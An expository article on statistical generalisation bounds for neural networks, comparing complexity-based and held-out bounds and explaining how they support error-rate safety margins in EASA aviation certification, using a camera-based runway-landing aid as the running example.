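# Generalisation bounds for neural networks: complexity-based and held-out approaches, and their use in setting safety margins

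## The question: how far can a measured error rate be trusted?

A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the data used to measure its accuracy. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to a finite set of examples will also hold for further examples. They can help an engineer who must show a regulator that a neural network is accurate enough, because the engineer can test the network only on a sample but must also justify a claim about cases outside it.

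Suppose developers train a network to find runways in images from a forward-looking camera on a small aircraft. They test it on 10,000 labelled images not used in training, and it gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 1%. What can they claim about its error rate in flight? They cannot simply claim 1%, because another 10,000 images would have given a slightly different figure, and the runways, weather and light the aircraft encounters may differ from those in the test images.

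The 1% figure is invented, but the system has a real counterpart. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes a landing aid that the Swiss company Daedalean built and then studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. The camera is its only external sensor. One neural network finds the runway in the full image, and a second estimates the runway's geometry from a crop. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and smooths the result over successive images, so an error on one image does not necessarily lead to wrong guidance.

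### Risk, gap and bound

The theory starts from a probability distribution P. For the landing network, P describes how often real approaches would produce each pair of an image x and its correct answer y. A loss ℓ scores the network's answer against y. The simplest loss is 0 if the network places the runway within some tolerance and 1 otherwise.

The true risk of a fixed network f is its expected loss on a new input from P:

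R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The empirical risk is its average loss on n particular examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Developers can compute the empirical risk but can't observe the true risk, because P contains far more images than anyone could collect. The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the empirical risk, R(f) − R̂(f). This definition assumes a fixed network, since the true risk would keep changing if the network continued to learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore limits the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) to models that developers freeze before approval.

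A generalisation bound then has the form

Pr[ R(f) − R̂(f) < ε ] > 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the draw of the data set. Here ε is the largest gap that the bound permits, and δ, the confidence parameter, is the share of possible data sets for which the bound may fail. Suppose the developers of the runway network had a bound with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. They could then state that its true risk is below 2%, by a method that goes wrong for fewer than one in a thousand of the data sets they might have drawn.

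Balduzzi and colleagues point out that, for a given family of models and a given δ, ε usually falls towards zero as the training data grow, so performance on new data can come as close as one likes to performance in development. But a certification project has a finite number of labelled images, and this limiting result does not give the value of ε for that number.

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what everybody knew without data. For a loss between 0 and 1, "the error rate is at most 140%" is correct but vacuous. A bound is tight if its value is close to the true risk. A bound can also fall between the two. For example, a proof that the runway network errs on at most 30% of images would not be vacuous, but no authority would let an aircraft land based on it.

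All of this holds only for the distribution that produced the data. Balduzzi and colleagues compared their network's errors on several validation sets. The errors on new images of runways used in training stayed close to those on the training images, but the errors on runways not used in training spread more widely and their medians moved away from zero. The researchers concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways. A bound for new images of familiar runways would therefore have been valid, but of little use to a pilot approaching an unfamiliar airfield.

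### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide their data into three sets. The learning algorithm fits the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare candidate models, and they hold back the test set until the model is final.

The way networks are trained in practice shows why a third set is necessary. Balduzzi and colleagues describe four successive training experiments. In the first, the training loss fell while the validation loss rose, the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples. A simpler model trained on more varied images did worse on both sets. Adding a schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) brought the two loss curves together, but the model still missed the target. It reached the target with more variation in the images and a lower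 learning rate. The team chose each change after looking at the validation results. After enough rounds of this, the validation set has helped to shape the network, much as the training set has, and the error measured on it is likely to be too low.

The remedy is to keep the test set from the team that trains the network. Ideally, according to Balduzzi and colleagues, a different team builds it from the written requirements, and its images are not labelled until the evaluation. In their own project, they collected no separate test set and used the validation set instead, which they say an actual certification would not allow. The flight tests of March 2021 supplied new data, partly from runways absent from training, but consisted of only two flights and eighteen approaches.

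### Why requirements cannot be traced to weights

Aviation already has a method for gaining confidence in software without relying on error rates. Under DO-178C, the guidance that avionics developers follow, a team traces system requirements to software requirements, and these to source code. Reviewers check every link. The team then tests the program against the requirements and reports which parts of the code the tests exercised. This process reveals code that serves no requirement and requirements that no code implements.

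This does not work for a trained network. Its behaviour is determined by its weights, usually millions of them, which Balduzzi and colleagues note nobody can inspect or understand one by one. No single weight implements the requirement "do not mistake a taxiway for a runway". Engineers could trace the training program to its requirements, which would show that training ran as designed, but the program does not contain the function used on the aircraft, because that function was learned from data.

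Balduzzi and colleagues asked what each group of objectives in DO-178C would mean for a network. Configuration management and quality assurance apply unchanged, and the software that executes the network can follow the ordinary rules. The changes are in verification, where Balduzzi and colleagues pair the report that traces source code to requirements with evidence that the final network meets its performance guarantees. The generalisation gap is one of their examples. They also pair the report on how much of the code the tests covered with an analysis of how well the test data cover the operating conditions. A statistical claim thus serves the purpose that a chain of documents served before, and a generalisation bound is one way to support it.

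### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls the new discipline learning assurance. Its concept paper defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, both that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process so that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, and that the component generalises well enough and is robust enough.

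EASA and Daedalean developed the idea in a joint report of March 2020, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. EASA presented the report as a first major step towards defining learning assurance and expected its "W-shaped" cycle to be key to making certification possible. According to Aviation Today (2021), the report established that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics is technically feasible, and its sequel covered some of the harder parts of the cycle.

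Aircraft makers usually draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to those for each part, and the right arm climbs back through the matching checks. The W has an additional peak in the middle, because a network needs checking twice, once after training and once after its transfer to the aircraft's computer. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out the steps that conventional development lacks:

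1. Data management: engineers collect, label and process the three data sets according to the requirements.
2. Learning process management: they settle the metrics, the candidate network designs and the strategy for choosing among them before training begins.
3. Model training: they train and validate in rounds until they have a best model.
4. Learning process verification: they evaluate that model on the test set, establish what performance they can guarantee and study its failures. This is the middle peak.
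5. Model implementation: they convert the model to run on the operational hardware, which may mean storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them.
6. Inference model verification and integration: they check the converted model's accuracy, speed and memory use, and its fit with the surrounding software.
7. Independent data and learning verification: they confirm that the data matched the requirements and that everyone used them correctly.

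A bound is introduced at step 4 and must still hold after step 5, since a proof about one set of weights does not automatically cover a compressed copy. Steps 1 and 7 protect the bound's assumptions. Cima and colleagues also correct the wording of the 2020 report, which they call somewhat misleading. The rounds of training and validation take place entirely within step 3 and must not use the test set. Developers may evaluate several models on the test set, but without careful control they risk invalidating the guarantee.

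The process leaves open how to obtain the guarantee. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA sets objectives that developers must meet, but there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use.

### The operational design domain

A bound holds for only one distribution, so that distribution must be specified. EASA does this in two layers. The operational domain defines the conditions under which the whole system is meant to work. The operational design domain (ODD) refines those conditions for the component that contains the network, in enough detail to guide data collection and the monitoring of inputs in service.

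For the landing aid, Balduzzi and colleagues list operating limits of this kind. The aircraft must be between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway, on a glide slope between 2.5° and 8°, and less than 5° off to the side. The sun must be more than 5° above the horizon, and visibility must exceed 4 km. The runway must have a hard surface and visible markings. A separate component checks for images outside the conditions under which the guarantees hold.

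Such a list specifies the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs, and defining P requires both. EASA distinguishes completeness, meaning that the data cover the domain, from representativeness, meaning that the data match the domain's frequencies. Balduzzi and colleagues measured completeness by dividing each position parameter into ten intervals, which split the domain into 1,000 boxes. About 700 contained at least one image. The empty boxes correspond to dangerous flight situations, where data are hard to gather. They also lacked images of desert surroundings and of runways wider than 50 metres, and they judged the data set incomplete. They did not attempt a full check of representativeness, on which the bound depends.

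### How bad is an error?

Whether a true risk below 2% would be good enough depends on what follows from an error. Aviation sorts failures into four classes, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and for the graver classes regulators permit only very low failure rates per flight hour. The same fault can fall into different classes according to who is flying. Balduzzi and colleagues worked this out for their system in two roles, adviser to a pilot in daylight and good visibility, and guide for an aircraft that lands itself:

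| Failure of the landing guidance | Advising a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, failure detected | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, failure not detected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, error detected | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, error not detected | Major | Catastrophic |

A pilot who loses the display can look out of the window with little extra work, but an autonomous aircraft that follows wrong guidance can fly into the ground if it has no independent monitor to detect the error.

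The class also determines how strict the development process must be, with level A the most demanding. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the guidance function level C in the advisory role and level A in the autonomous role, which they include only as an example. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says it will at first accept no learned components with parts at level A or B, because means of compliance do not yet exist for several of the hardest objectives. It also rules out lowering the level of parts within such a component. Under these rules, only the advisory system is a candidate for approval.

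### Two families of bound, two meanings of "margin"

Researchers have proposed many generalisation bounds. In 2024, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues), a research project for EASA on the approval of machine learning, completed a classification of these bounds that the 2020 report had begun. For an engineer with a limited number of labelled images, the main difference between bounds is which data they use.

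A complexity-based bound takes the error on the training data and adds an allowance that grows with the complexity of the model class or of the trained network. A held-out bound takes the error on data not used in training and adds an allowance that depends mainly on the number of held-out examples.

Complexity-based bounds let developers train on every labelled image, whereas held-out bounds require them to set some aside. This difference matters when each image requires a flight and an annotator's time, but a complexity-based bound is useful only if its allowance for complexity is small.

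Developers can use either kind of bound to set a performance margin, the amount by which measured performance must beat the requirement to allow for the generalisation gap. If the runway network is allowed to err on at most 2% of images and the bound gives ε = 0.5 percentage points, they need a measured error of 1.5% or less.

In the literature on neural networks, "margin" can also mean classification margin, the difference between the score a classifier gives to the right class and its highest score for a wrong one. If a network scores an image of a runway 0.9 for "runway" and 0.3 for "taxiway", its next highest score, the classification margin is 0.6. This margin measures how decisively the network separates the classes, and some complexity-based bounds depend on it. It is unrelated to the safety margin, which is the reserve a regulator wants between a measured error rate and a permitted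 one.

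## What "for almost all data sets, on average" promises

A generalisation bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data sets that could have been drawn, the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most ε. The true risk is itself an average over the inputs the network will receive later. The bound therefore guarantees a small gap for almost all data sets, on average over inputs. This is different from a guarantee that holds on average over data sets, for almost all inputs.

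Suppose a thousand teams each collect their own 10,000 runway images by the same procedure and train a network with the same program. Each team gets a different network with its own true risk. Some teams are unlucky in the images they collect, and their networks' true risks lie further above the training errors. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, on average no more than one team in the thousand has a gap of a percentage point or more between the two.

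In his lecture slides, Shawe Taylor (2024) describes learning theory as fixing the algorithm, the class of functions and the sample size, then generating random training sets to get a distribution of test errors. High-probability bounds concern the tail of that distribution. For a held-out bound, the network is fixed and the test sets are random, but δ still limits the probability of drawing a data set for which the bound fails.

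Gerchinovitz distinguishes the risk from the expected risk in *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*. The risk of a classifier f̂ trained on the data Dₙ is Pr[Y ≠ f̂(X) | Dₙ], the chance of an error on a new input given those particular training data. The expected risk, Pr[Y ≠ f̂(X)], also averages over all the training sets that might have come up, so it describes the training procedure rather than the particular network on the aircraft.

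### The wording in the aviation reports

The joint EASA–Daedalean report of 2020 is the common reference for the later aviation documents. Balduzzi and colleagues, who refer readers to it for details, define the out-of-sample error (their term for the true risk) as an expected value over inputs and attach the probability to the training set, as in the reading given above. Their formula therefore concerns the average over all images and gives no guarantee for any single image. Their prose is looser, and a hurried reader could take it as a guarantee for each image, because it describes learning theory as the study of models with provably good performance "on all points of the input space" and adds only that this holds in a probabilistic setting.

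The word "uniformly" can also mislead. Balduzzi and colleagues want training data sampled uniformly from the input space, by which they mean according to its probability measure. They are asking for a representative sample, which need not contain equal numbers of images of every kind of weather.

Galibert and colleagues give the statement both in words and as a formula in the final report of the MLEAP project, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), but the two differ. In words, the theorem is that for any distribution, with high probability over a randomly drawn sample, the learned model has a loss no greater than ε. The formula instead limits the size of the gap to ε. A network that gets 20% of its training images wrong and 20.5% of new ones satisfies the formula with ε = 0.01 but fails the description in words. The formula is correct, and it agrees with the form that Galibert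 and colleagues take from the 2020 report, in which the gap stays below a value that depends on δ and the size of the data set, among other things.

"For any distribution" means only that the developers can use the theorem without knowing P. The bound may not hold if P changes. Apart from these slips, both reports correctly apply the probability to the data set and the average to the inputs.

Both also rely on independent draws. Cima and colleagues note that the 2020 report's notation for a data set includes independence, and they ask for it in the operational data as well as in the training, validation and test sets. Gerchinovitz calls the assumptions strong and explains that independence is a way to make information grow with the number of examples. Ten thousand successive frames from a handful of approaches show nearly the same scenes repeatedly, so they contain far less information than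 10,000 independent draws. "Almost all data sets" refers only to data sets gathered by independent draws.

### What the statement leaves open

The bound is on the network's average error over images, not its error on any single image. A network with a true risk of 1% still gets some images wrong, and the bound gives no way to tell which ones.

Groups of images can also do much worse than the average. Suppose the invented runway network must also work in fog, which the operating limits of the real landing aid exclude. Fog makes up 2% of the images, and the network gets 30% of those wrong. On the rest it errs on 0.41%. The overall error rate is

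0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.41% ≈ 0.6% + 0.4% = 1%.

A typical test of 10,000 images would then contain 60 errors among 200 foggy images and 40 among the other 9,800. But for a crew approaching in fog, nearly every image is foggy, so the error rate is about 30%.

If a group makes up a share q of the inputs and the true risk is R, the error rate inside the group can be as high as R/q. For example, if foggy images make up 2% of the inputs and the true risk is 1%, the error rate on foggy images can be as high as 50%. If the developers can show only that the true risk is below 2%, they can't rule out that the network fails on almost every foggy image.

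The developers can apply a bound to the foggy images alone, but this takes a lot of data, and they can do it only for groups they have thought of. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for held-out data, 10,000 test images give ε = 1.9 percentage points at δ = 0.001, whereas 200 foggy images give 13 points. To get 1.9 points in fog, the developers need 10,000 foggy images, which means collecting about half a million images in all if they wait for fog to occur at its natural rate.

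The statement also doesn't establish whether the gap is below ε for the particular images the team has collected. The probability that an approved network is bad can also differ greatly from δ. Suppose 1,000 networks come up for approval, 990 of them exceed the permitted error rate, and the test passes a bad network with probability 0.001. About one bad network gets through. If all ten good networks pass as well, about one approved network in eleven is bad, although every test had δ = 0.001. To calculate that share, a regulator would need to know how many of the candidates were bad to begin with, and no generalisation bound provides this.

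A team that collects a fresh test set after every failed test gives a bad network another chance to pass by luck. Ten attempts raise the probability of a false pass from 0.1% to about 1%.

Finally, the guarantee holds only for the distribution the data were drawn from. At an airfield where 20% of the images show fog, the same network errs on 6.3% of all images. Cima and colleagues retell a machine learning folk tale about a tank detector that relied only on the time of day. Its data should have included both tanks and empty scenes at all hours, but did not. A bound for that detector could still have been correct for photographs taken on the same schedule.

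### Bounds on the average gap

Some bounds average over data sets as well. They have the form

E[ R(f_D) − R̂(f_D) ] ≤ ε,

where f_D is the network that results from the data set D and the expectation runs over D. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) treat such guarantees in expectation as a category of their own, concerned with performance in the average case. For the thousand teams, a bound of this kind limits the mean of their gaps but not the gap of any one team.

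A guarantee that holds on average over data sets can mean very little. When a fixed network is tested on held-out images, its measured error rate, averaged over all possible test sets, equals its true risk, so the average gap between the two is zero. Because positive and negative gaps cancel, this is as true for a test of one image, where the measured error rate is either 0% or 100%, as for a test of 10,000.

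For training data the average gap is harder to control, but there are two well-known ways to limit it. One is uniform stability. A training algorithm has uniform stability β if replacing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most β. The average gap is then also at most β. This gap is the average difference between the network's loss on a new example z′ and its loss on a training example z. If we swap the two and retrain, z′ is in the training set and z is new. Because both come independently from P, the original network's loss on z′ has the same average as the retrained network's loss on z. The average gap is therefore the average difference between the two networks' losses on z. Their training sets differ in only one example, so that difference is at most β.

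Galibert and colleagues point out that a weakness of uniform stability is that it depends only on the algorithm, not on the data or the labels. They also describe experiments in which neural networks learned random labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. A network that has memorised random labels makes almost no errors on its training images but errs on 90% of new ones, so the average gap is close to 90 percentage points and β must be at least 0.9. The same β applies when the same algorithm learns from correct labels, so the bound is nearly vacuous there, however well the network performs.

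The other way is to measure how much the trained network reveals about its data. In *Generalization Bounds* (2023), Hellström, Durisi and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a rule, possibly a random one, for selecting a hypothesis given a training set. One can therefore treat training as a noisy channel from the data set D to the weights W. The mutual information I(W; D) measures how much the weights tell an observer about the data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, Xu and Raginsky (2017) proved that

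| E[ R(W) − R̂(W) ] | ≤ √( I(W; D) / 2n ).

If the weights don't depend on the data, the mutual information and the average gap are both zero. The mutual information is large when the weights encode the training images, which makes the bound weak. With 10,000 images, the bound falls to one percentage point only if the weights carry no more than 2 nats (roughly 3 bits) of information about the data, which is very little for a network with millions of weights. The mutual information also depends on the unknown distribution, so developers can't compute it directly and need an upper limit on it.

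Such a limit is easy to find for small decisions. Suppose a team trains four networks and only then uses 10,000 validation images to choose one. The choice can reveal at most ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats of information about those images, so the chosen network's validation error is, on average, at most 0.8 percentage points below its true error.

### Why a certifier wants more than an average

A certifier has one applicant with one data set. Shawe-Taylor similarly prefers high-probability bounds because the mean can mislead when the learner has only one sample.

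An average does imply something about single data sets, through Markov's inequality. If a quantity Z is never negative, then for any a > 0

Pr[ Z ≥ a ] ≤ E[Z] / a.

Every outcome with Z ≥ a adds at least a times its probability to the average. If these outcomes had a total probability above E[Z]/a, they alone would push the average above E[Z]. The gap R − R̂ can be negative, so the inequality is applied to its absolute value, |R − R̂|, which gives ε = E|R − R̂| / δ.

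If a fixed network with a true risk of 1% is tested on 10,000 images, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The average size of the gap between the measured error rate and the true risk is therefore at most 0.1 percentage points. The table compares the bounds that follow from this average with those from Hoeffding's inequality for the same test.

| δ | ε from the average gap, by Markov | ε by Hoeffding |
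|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.01 | 10 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.001 | about 100 points | 1.9 points |

The Markov and Hoeffding bounds are about equally tight at δ = 0.1, but the Markov bound is vacuous at δ = 0.001. Making δ a hundred times smaller makes Markov's ε a hundred times larger but Hoeffding's only 1.7 times larger, because Hoeffding's ε depends on δ through the square root of a logarithm.

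Markov's inequality gives the best bound that follows from the average alone. A training procedure could produce a perfect network from 999 of every 1,000 data sets and a network that is always wrong from the remaining one. Its average error rate would be 0.1%, so a certifier who knows only that average cannot rule this procedure out.

Conversely, a bound that holds for almost all data sets implies an only slightly weaker bound on the average. If the gap is below ε with probability 1 − δ and can never exceed 1, its average is at most ε + δ.

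With stable algorithms, researchers can do better than Markov by using stability a second time. Replacing one training example changes the gap itself by at most 2β + 1/n, and an inequality due to McDiarmid then limits how far the gap can stray from its average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R − R̂ ≤ β + (2nβ + 1) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 10,000, β = 0.001 and δ = 0.001, the average gap is at most 0.1 percentage points, but the high-probability bound is 39 points. Later proofs have shrunk the second term considerably. Even so, an applicant who quotes the 0.1 figure has bounded only the average over data sets, and a certifier needs a bound that holds for almost all of them.

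### Conformal prediction: three meanings of 90%

Split conformal prediction attaches an error range to each answer of a trained model. Its usual guarantee holds on average over data sets, and the mathematics is simple enough to show exactly how the result can vary from one data set to another.

Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway's centre line. The developers set aside 1,000 calibration images, compute the size of the network's error on each, and sort these errors. For 90% coverage they take the 901st smallest, say 4 metres. In flight, the system reports every estimate with a margin of plus or minus 4 metres. In general, with n calibration images and a permitted share α of misses, the developers take the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

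The new image and the calibration images come independently from the same distribution, so the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the 901st smallest calibration error is therefore 901/1,001, just over 90%. This proof doesn't depend on the quality of the network, so a poor network gets a wide range but still has 90% coverage.

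This probability is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the new image, and statisticians call it marginal coverage. But developers calibrate once, and the system's coverage is then a fixed number that depends on which 1,000 images they drew. If the errors vary continuously, so that ties do not occur, this number follows a Beta distribution with parameters 901 and 100 across possible calibration sets. Its mean is 90.0% and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90%. One in twenty gives less than about 88.4%, and one in a thousand gives less than about 87%.

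The developers know this distribution, so they can correct for it. If they use roughly the 929th smallest error instead of the 901st, coverage is at least 90% for all but one in a thousand calibration sets. This makes the range somewhat wider but gives them a calibration-conditional guarantee, which has the same form as a high-probability generalisation bound and suits a certifier for the same reason.

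Both guarantees still average over inputs. A range of 4 metres could be right for 91% of clear images and 40% of foggy ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%. Calibrating separately for fog would fix this in principle, but only about 20 of 1,000 images are foggy, and with 20 calibration images the coverage has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

No method can usefully guarantee 90% for each individual image without assumptions about the distribution. Lei and Wasserman (2014), building on work by Vovk, showed that any method with such a guarantee for every possible distribution must produce ranges of infinite average length wherever the same input practically never occurs twice, as with camera images. The data then contain no other example of exactly that image, so a distribution with a quite different right answer for it could have produced the same data. A range that is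 safe against all such distributions has to include every possible answer.

Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) studied a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every group above a certain size. For groups that make up at least 2% of all images, a crude method that works is to require 99.8% coverage overall. The misses are then at most 0.2% of all images, and so at most a tenth of any such group. The researchers proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the distribution. For narrower ranges, developers have to name the groups in advance and collect calibration images for each.

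## Theory of held-out bounds

A held-out bound requires that the network be final before anyone uses the test data, and that the test images be independent draws from the operating distribution P. The proof uses no other fact about the network.

### Each test image as a coin toss

Suppose the runway network is final and has a true risk R. The network then gets each new image from P wrong with probability R, whatever happened on the images before it. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, therefore treats each test example as the toss of a biased coin. The number of errors K among n images follows the binomial distribution,

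Pr[ K = k ] = C(n, k) · Rᵏ · (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of n. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, gives its mean as nR and the standard deviation of the measured error rate as √(R(1 − R)/n).

The number of weights doesn't appear in any of these formulas. If a network with a billion weights and a rule with three adjustable settings both err on 1% of images, their number of errors on a test set of a given size has the same distribution. The argument fails for training images because training adjusts the weights to fit those images, so the network depends on the same images used to measure its error.

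Langford describes testing as an exchange between a learner and a verifier. The learner commits to a classifier before the verifier draws examples and calculates the bound. The only unverifiable assumption in his model is that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

### Hoeffding's bound

For a fixed network and any loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding proved in 1963 that

Pr[ R − R̂ ≥ ε ] ≤ exp(−2nε²).

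Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.01, ε is √(4.605/20,000) = 0.015, which is the 1.5 percentage points in the previous section's table. If the runway network gets 1% of these images wrong, the developers can claim a true risk below about 2.5% with 99% confidence. Halving ε takes four times as many images, but raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes 1.5 times as many.

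Langford's derivation shows where this bound loses precision. He first applies Markov's inequality to an exponential function of the error count. For R > k/n, this gives

Pr[ K ≤ k ] ≤ exp(−n · KL(k/n ‖ R)), where KL(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

KL measures how easily data can distinguish an error rate of q from an error rate of p. Langford then obtains Hoeffding's formula by replacing KL with 2(R − k/n)², which is simpler and never larger.

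This replacement loosens the bound only slightly when error rates are near 50%, but greatly when they are near zero. Suppose a network with a true risk of 2% is tested on 10,000 images. The first expression limits the probability of a measured error rate of 1% or less to about e⁻³¹, which is less than one in ten trillion. Hoeffding's expression limits it only to e⁻², or 14%. The difference arises because the variance of a single toss, R(1 − R), is 0.25 at R = 50% but only about 0.01 at R = 1%. Hoeffding's ε is the same for every measured error rate, so it has to be large enough for the highest variance.

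### The exact binomial limit

Developers can avoid the approximations by calculating directly with the binomial distribution, as Clopper and Pearson did in 1934. After observing k errors in n images, they discard every error rate p at which k or fewer errors would have probability below δ. The largest remaining value of p is the upper limit on the true risk.

The true risk R is discarded only if the test produces one of the low counts that together have a probability below δ. The limit therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

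For 100 errors in 10,000 images and δ = 0.01, the upper limit on the true error rate is 1.26%. At that rate, a test of 10,000 images would have a 1% chance of producing 100 or fewer errors. The allowance ε is then 0.26 percentage points, about a sixth of the 1.5 points from Hoeffding's inequality.

Langford calls this bound essentially perfectly tight, because for classifiers with a large enough true error it fails on a share δ of test sets and no fewer. According to *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021), the bound is tight partly because its proof uses the tail of the distribution directly, which computers can now invert easily. The calculation applies to any yes-or-no failure. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) counts violations in newly sampled scenarios to bound how often a system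 leaves the region that engineers have calculated it can reach.

Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the measured error rate plus or minus two standard deviations, which assumes that the measured rate follows a bell curve. When he did this for decision trees on a collection of public data sets, some intervals extended below 0% or above 100%. Worse, a classifier with no test errors gets an interval of zero width, which implies that its true error rate is exactly zero.

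### Bounds that use the variance

The exact limit uses the binomial distribution, so it applies only when each output is counted as right or wrong. Hoeffding's bound also covers losses that vary by degree, such as the runway network's position error scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but it is again loose when most losses are close to zero.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from an inequality due to Bennett, which belongs to the same family as Bernstein's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

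R − R̂ ≤ √( 2V ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / 3n,

where V is the variance of the loss. When V is small, the first term nearly vanishes and the second shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. But developers don't know V, so Maurer and Pontil prove a version with the variance Vₙ measured on the same sample:

R − R̂ ≤ √( 2Vₙ ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1).

The constants are larger because the variance has to be estimated. The table shows the results of applying the three methods to error counts from 10,000 test images, with δ = 0.01. Each entry in the last three columns is an upper limit on the true risk.

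| Errors | Measured error rate | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.52% | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.62% | 0.33% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.52% | 1.45% | 1.26% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11.52% | 11.10% | 10.72% |

The methods give similar limits at a measured error rate of 10%, but with no errors, Hoeffding's limit is about thirty times the exact one. For counts, there is no reason to use anything but the exact limit, and the empirical Bernstein bound is a good choice for graded losses with a small variance.

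Researchers are still seeking better bounds for graded losses. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) extends the idea behind the exact bound. Its method considers all distributions compatible with the sample at the chosen confidence level and takes the most extreme value of the quantity of interest among them.

### How many images a low error rate requires

The calculation is simplest when the network makes no errors. If its true risk were p, it would get n images right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers can rule out p once this probability falls to δ, which happens at

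n = ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

For 99% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 4.6. To support the claim that a network errs on at most 0.1% of images, the developers need 4,603 test images without an error. Lowering the maximum error rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many images. The table gives rounded numbers of test images for 99% confidence.

| Claimed limit on true risk | No errors | One error | Ten errors | No errors, by Hoeffding |
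|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 660 | 2,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 6,600 | 20,000 | 2.3 million |
| 0.01% | 46,000 | 66,000 | 200,000 | 230 million |
| 0.001% | 460,000 | 660,000 | 2 million | 23 billion |

Hoeffding's numbers grow a hundredfold in each row, because its ε shrinks only with the square root of n.

The column for no errors gives the smallest possible test, but a good network can easily fail it. A network with a true risk of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 10% chance of getting all 4,603 images right. In a test of about 20,000 images that allows ten errors, it passes more than half the time. Developers who expect their network to be only a little better than required therefore need many more images than the minimum. Even the last row is far from the rates that regulators set for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion flight hours.

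### Choosing among several models

So far the developers have had only one network. If they use the held-out images to choose the best of M networks, the chosen network may have scored best on those images partly by luck.

The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If the bound for each network fails with probability δ/M, the probability that any of the M bounds fails is at most δ. All M bounds then hold together, including the one for the winner. Hoeffding's formula becomes

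ε = √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.01, choosing among 1,000 candidates raises ε from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points, and choosing among a million raises it to 3.0. If the chosen network errs on 1% of the images, the margin from the exact limit rises from 0.26 to 0.49 percentage points with 1,000 candidates. M must include the networks that the team discarded after seeing their scores. It doesn't include networks that the training algorithm could have produced but didn't, although a bound based on training data has to cover those.

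A team can use the same method to get a separate bound for each of several groups of images. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) sorts inputs into K bins and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin with failure probability δ/K. All K intervals then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

Alternatively, the team can choose the winner on one half of the held-out images and test it on the other half. The team tests only one network on the second half, so ln M disappears, but n falls to 5,000. Hoeffding's ε is then 2.1 points, compared with 2.4 for 1,000 candidates on all 10,000 images. By this formula, an even split gives the smaller ε whenever M exceeds 1/δ, which here means more than 100 candidates. However, choosing on fewer images makes the team somewhat more likely to pick an inferior network.

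### A validation bound for deep learning

Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, combine the union bound with a Bernstein inequality. Let m be the number of validation examples and F the set of candidate models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2C ln(|F|/δ) / 3m + √( 2γ² ln(|F|/δ) / m ).

C bounds how far the loss on any one example can be from the true risk, and γ² bounds the variance of the loss. The set F may depend on the training data in any way, but not on the validation data. For example, F could contain the network after each pass through the training set, for every combination of training settings, provided that its training accuracy was at least 99.5%.

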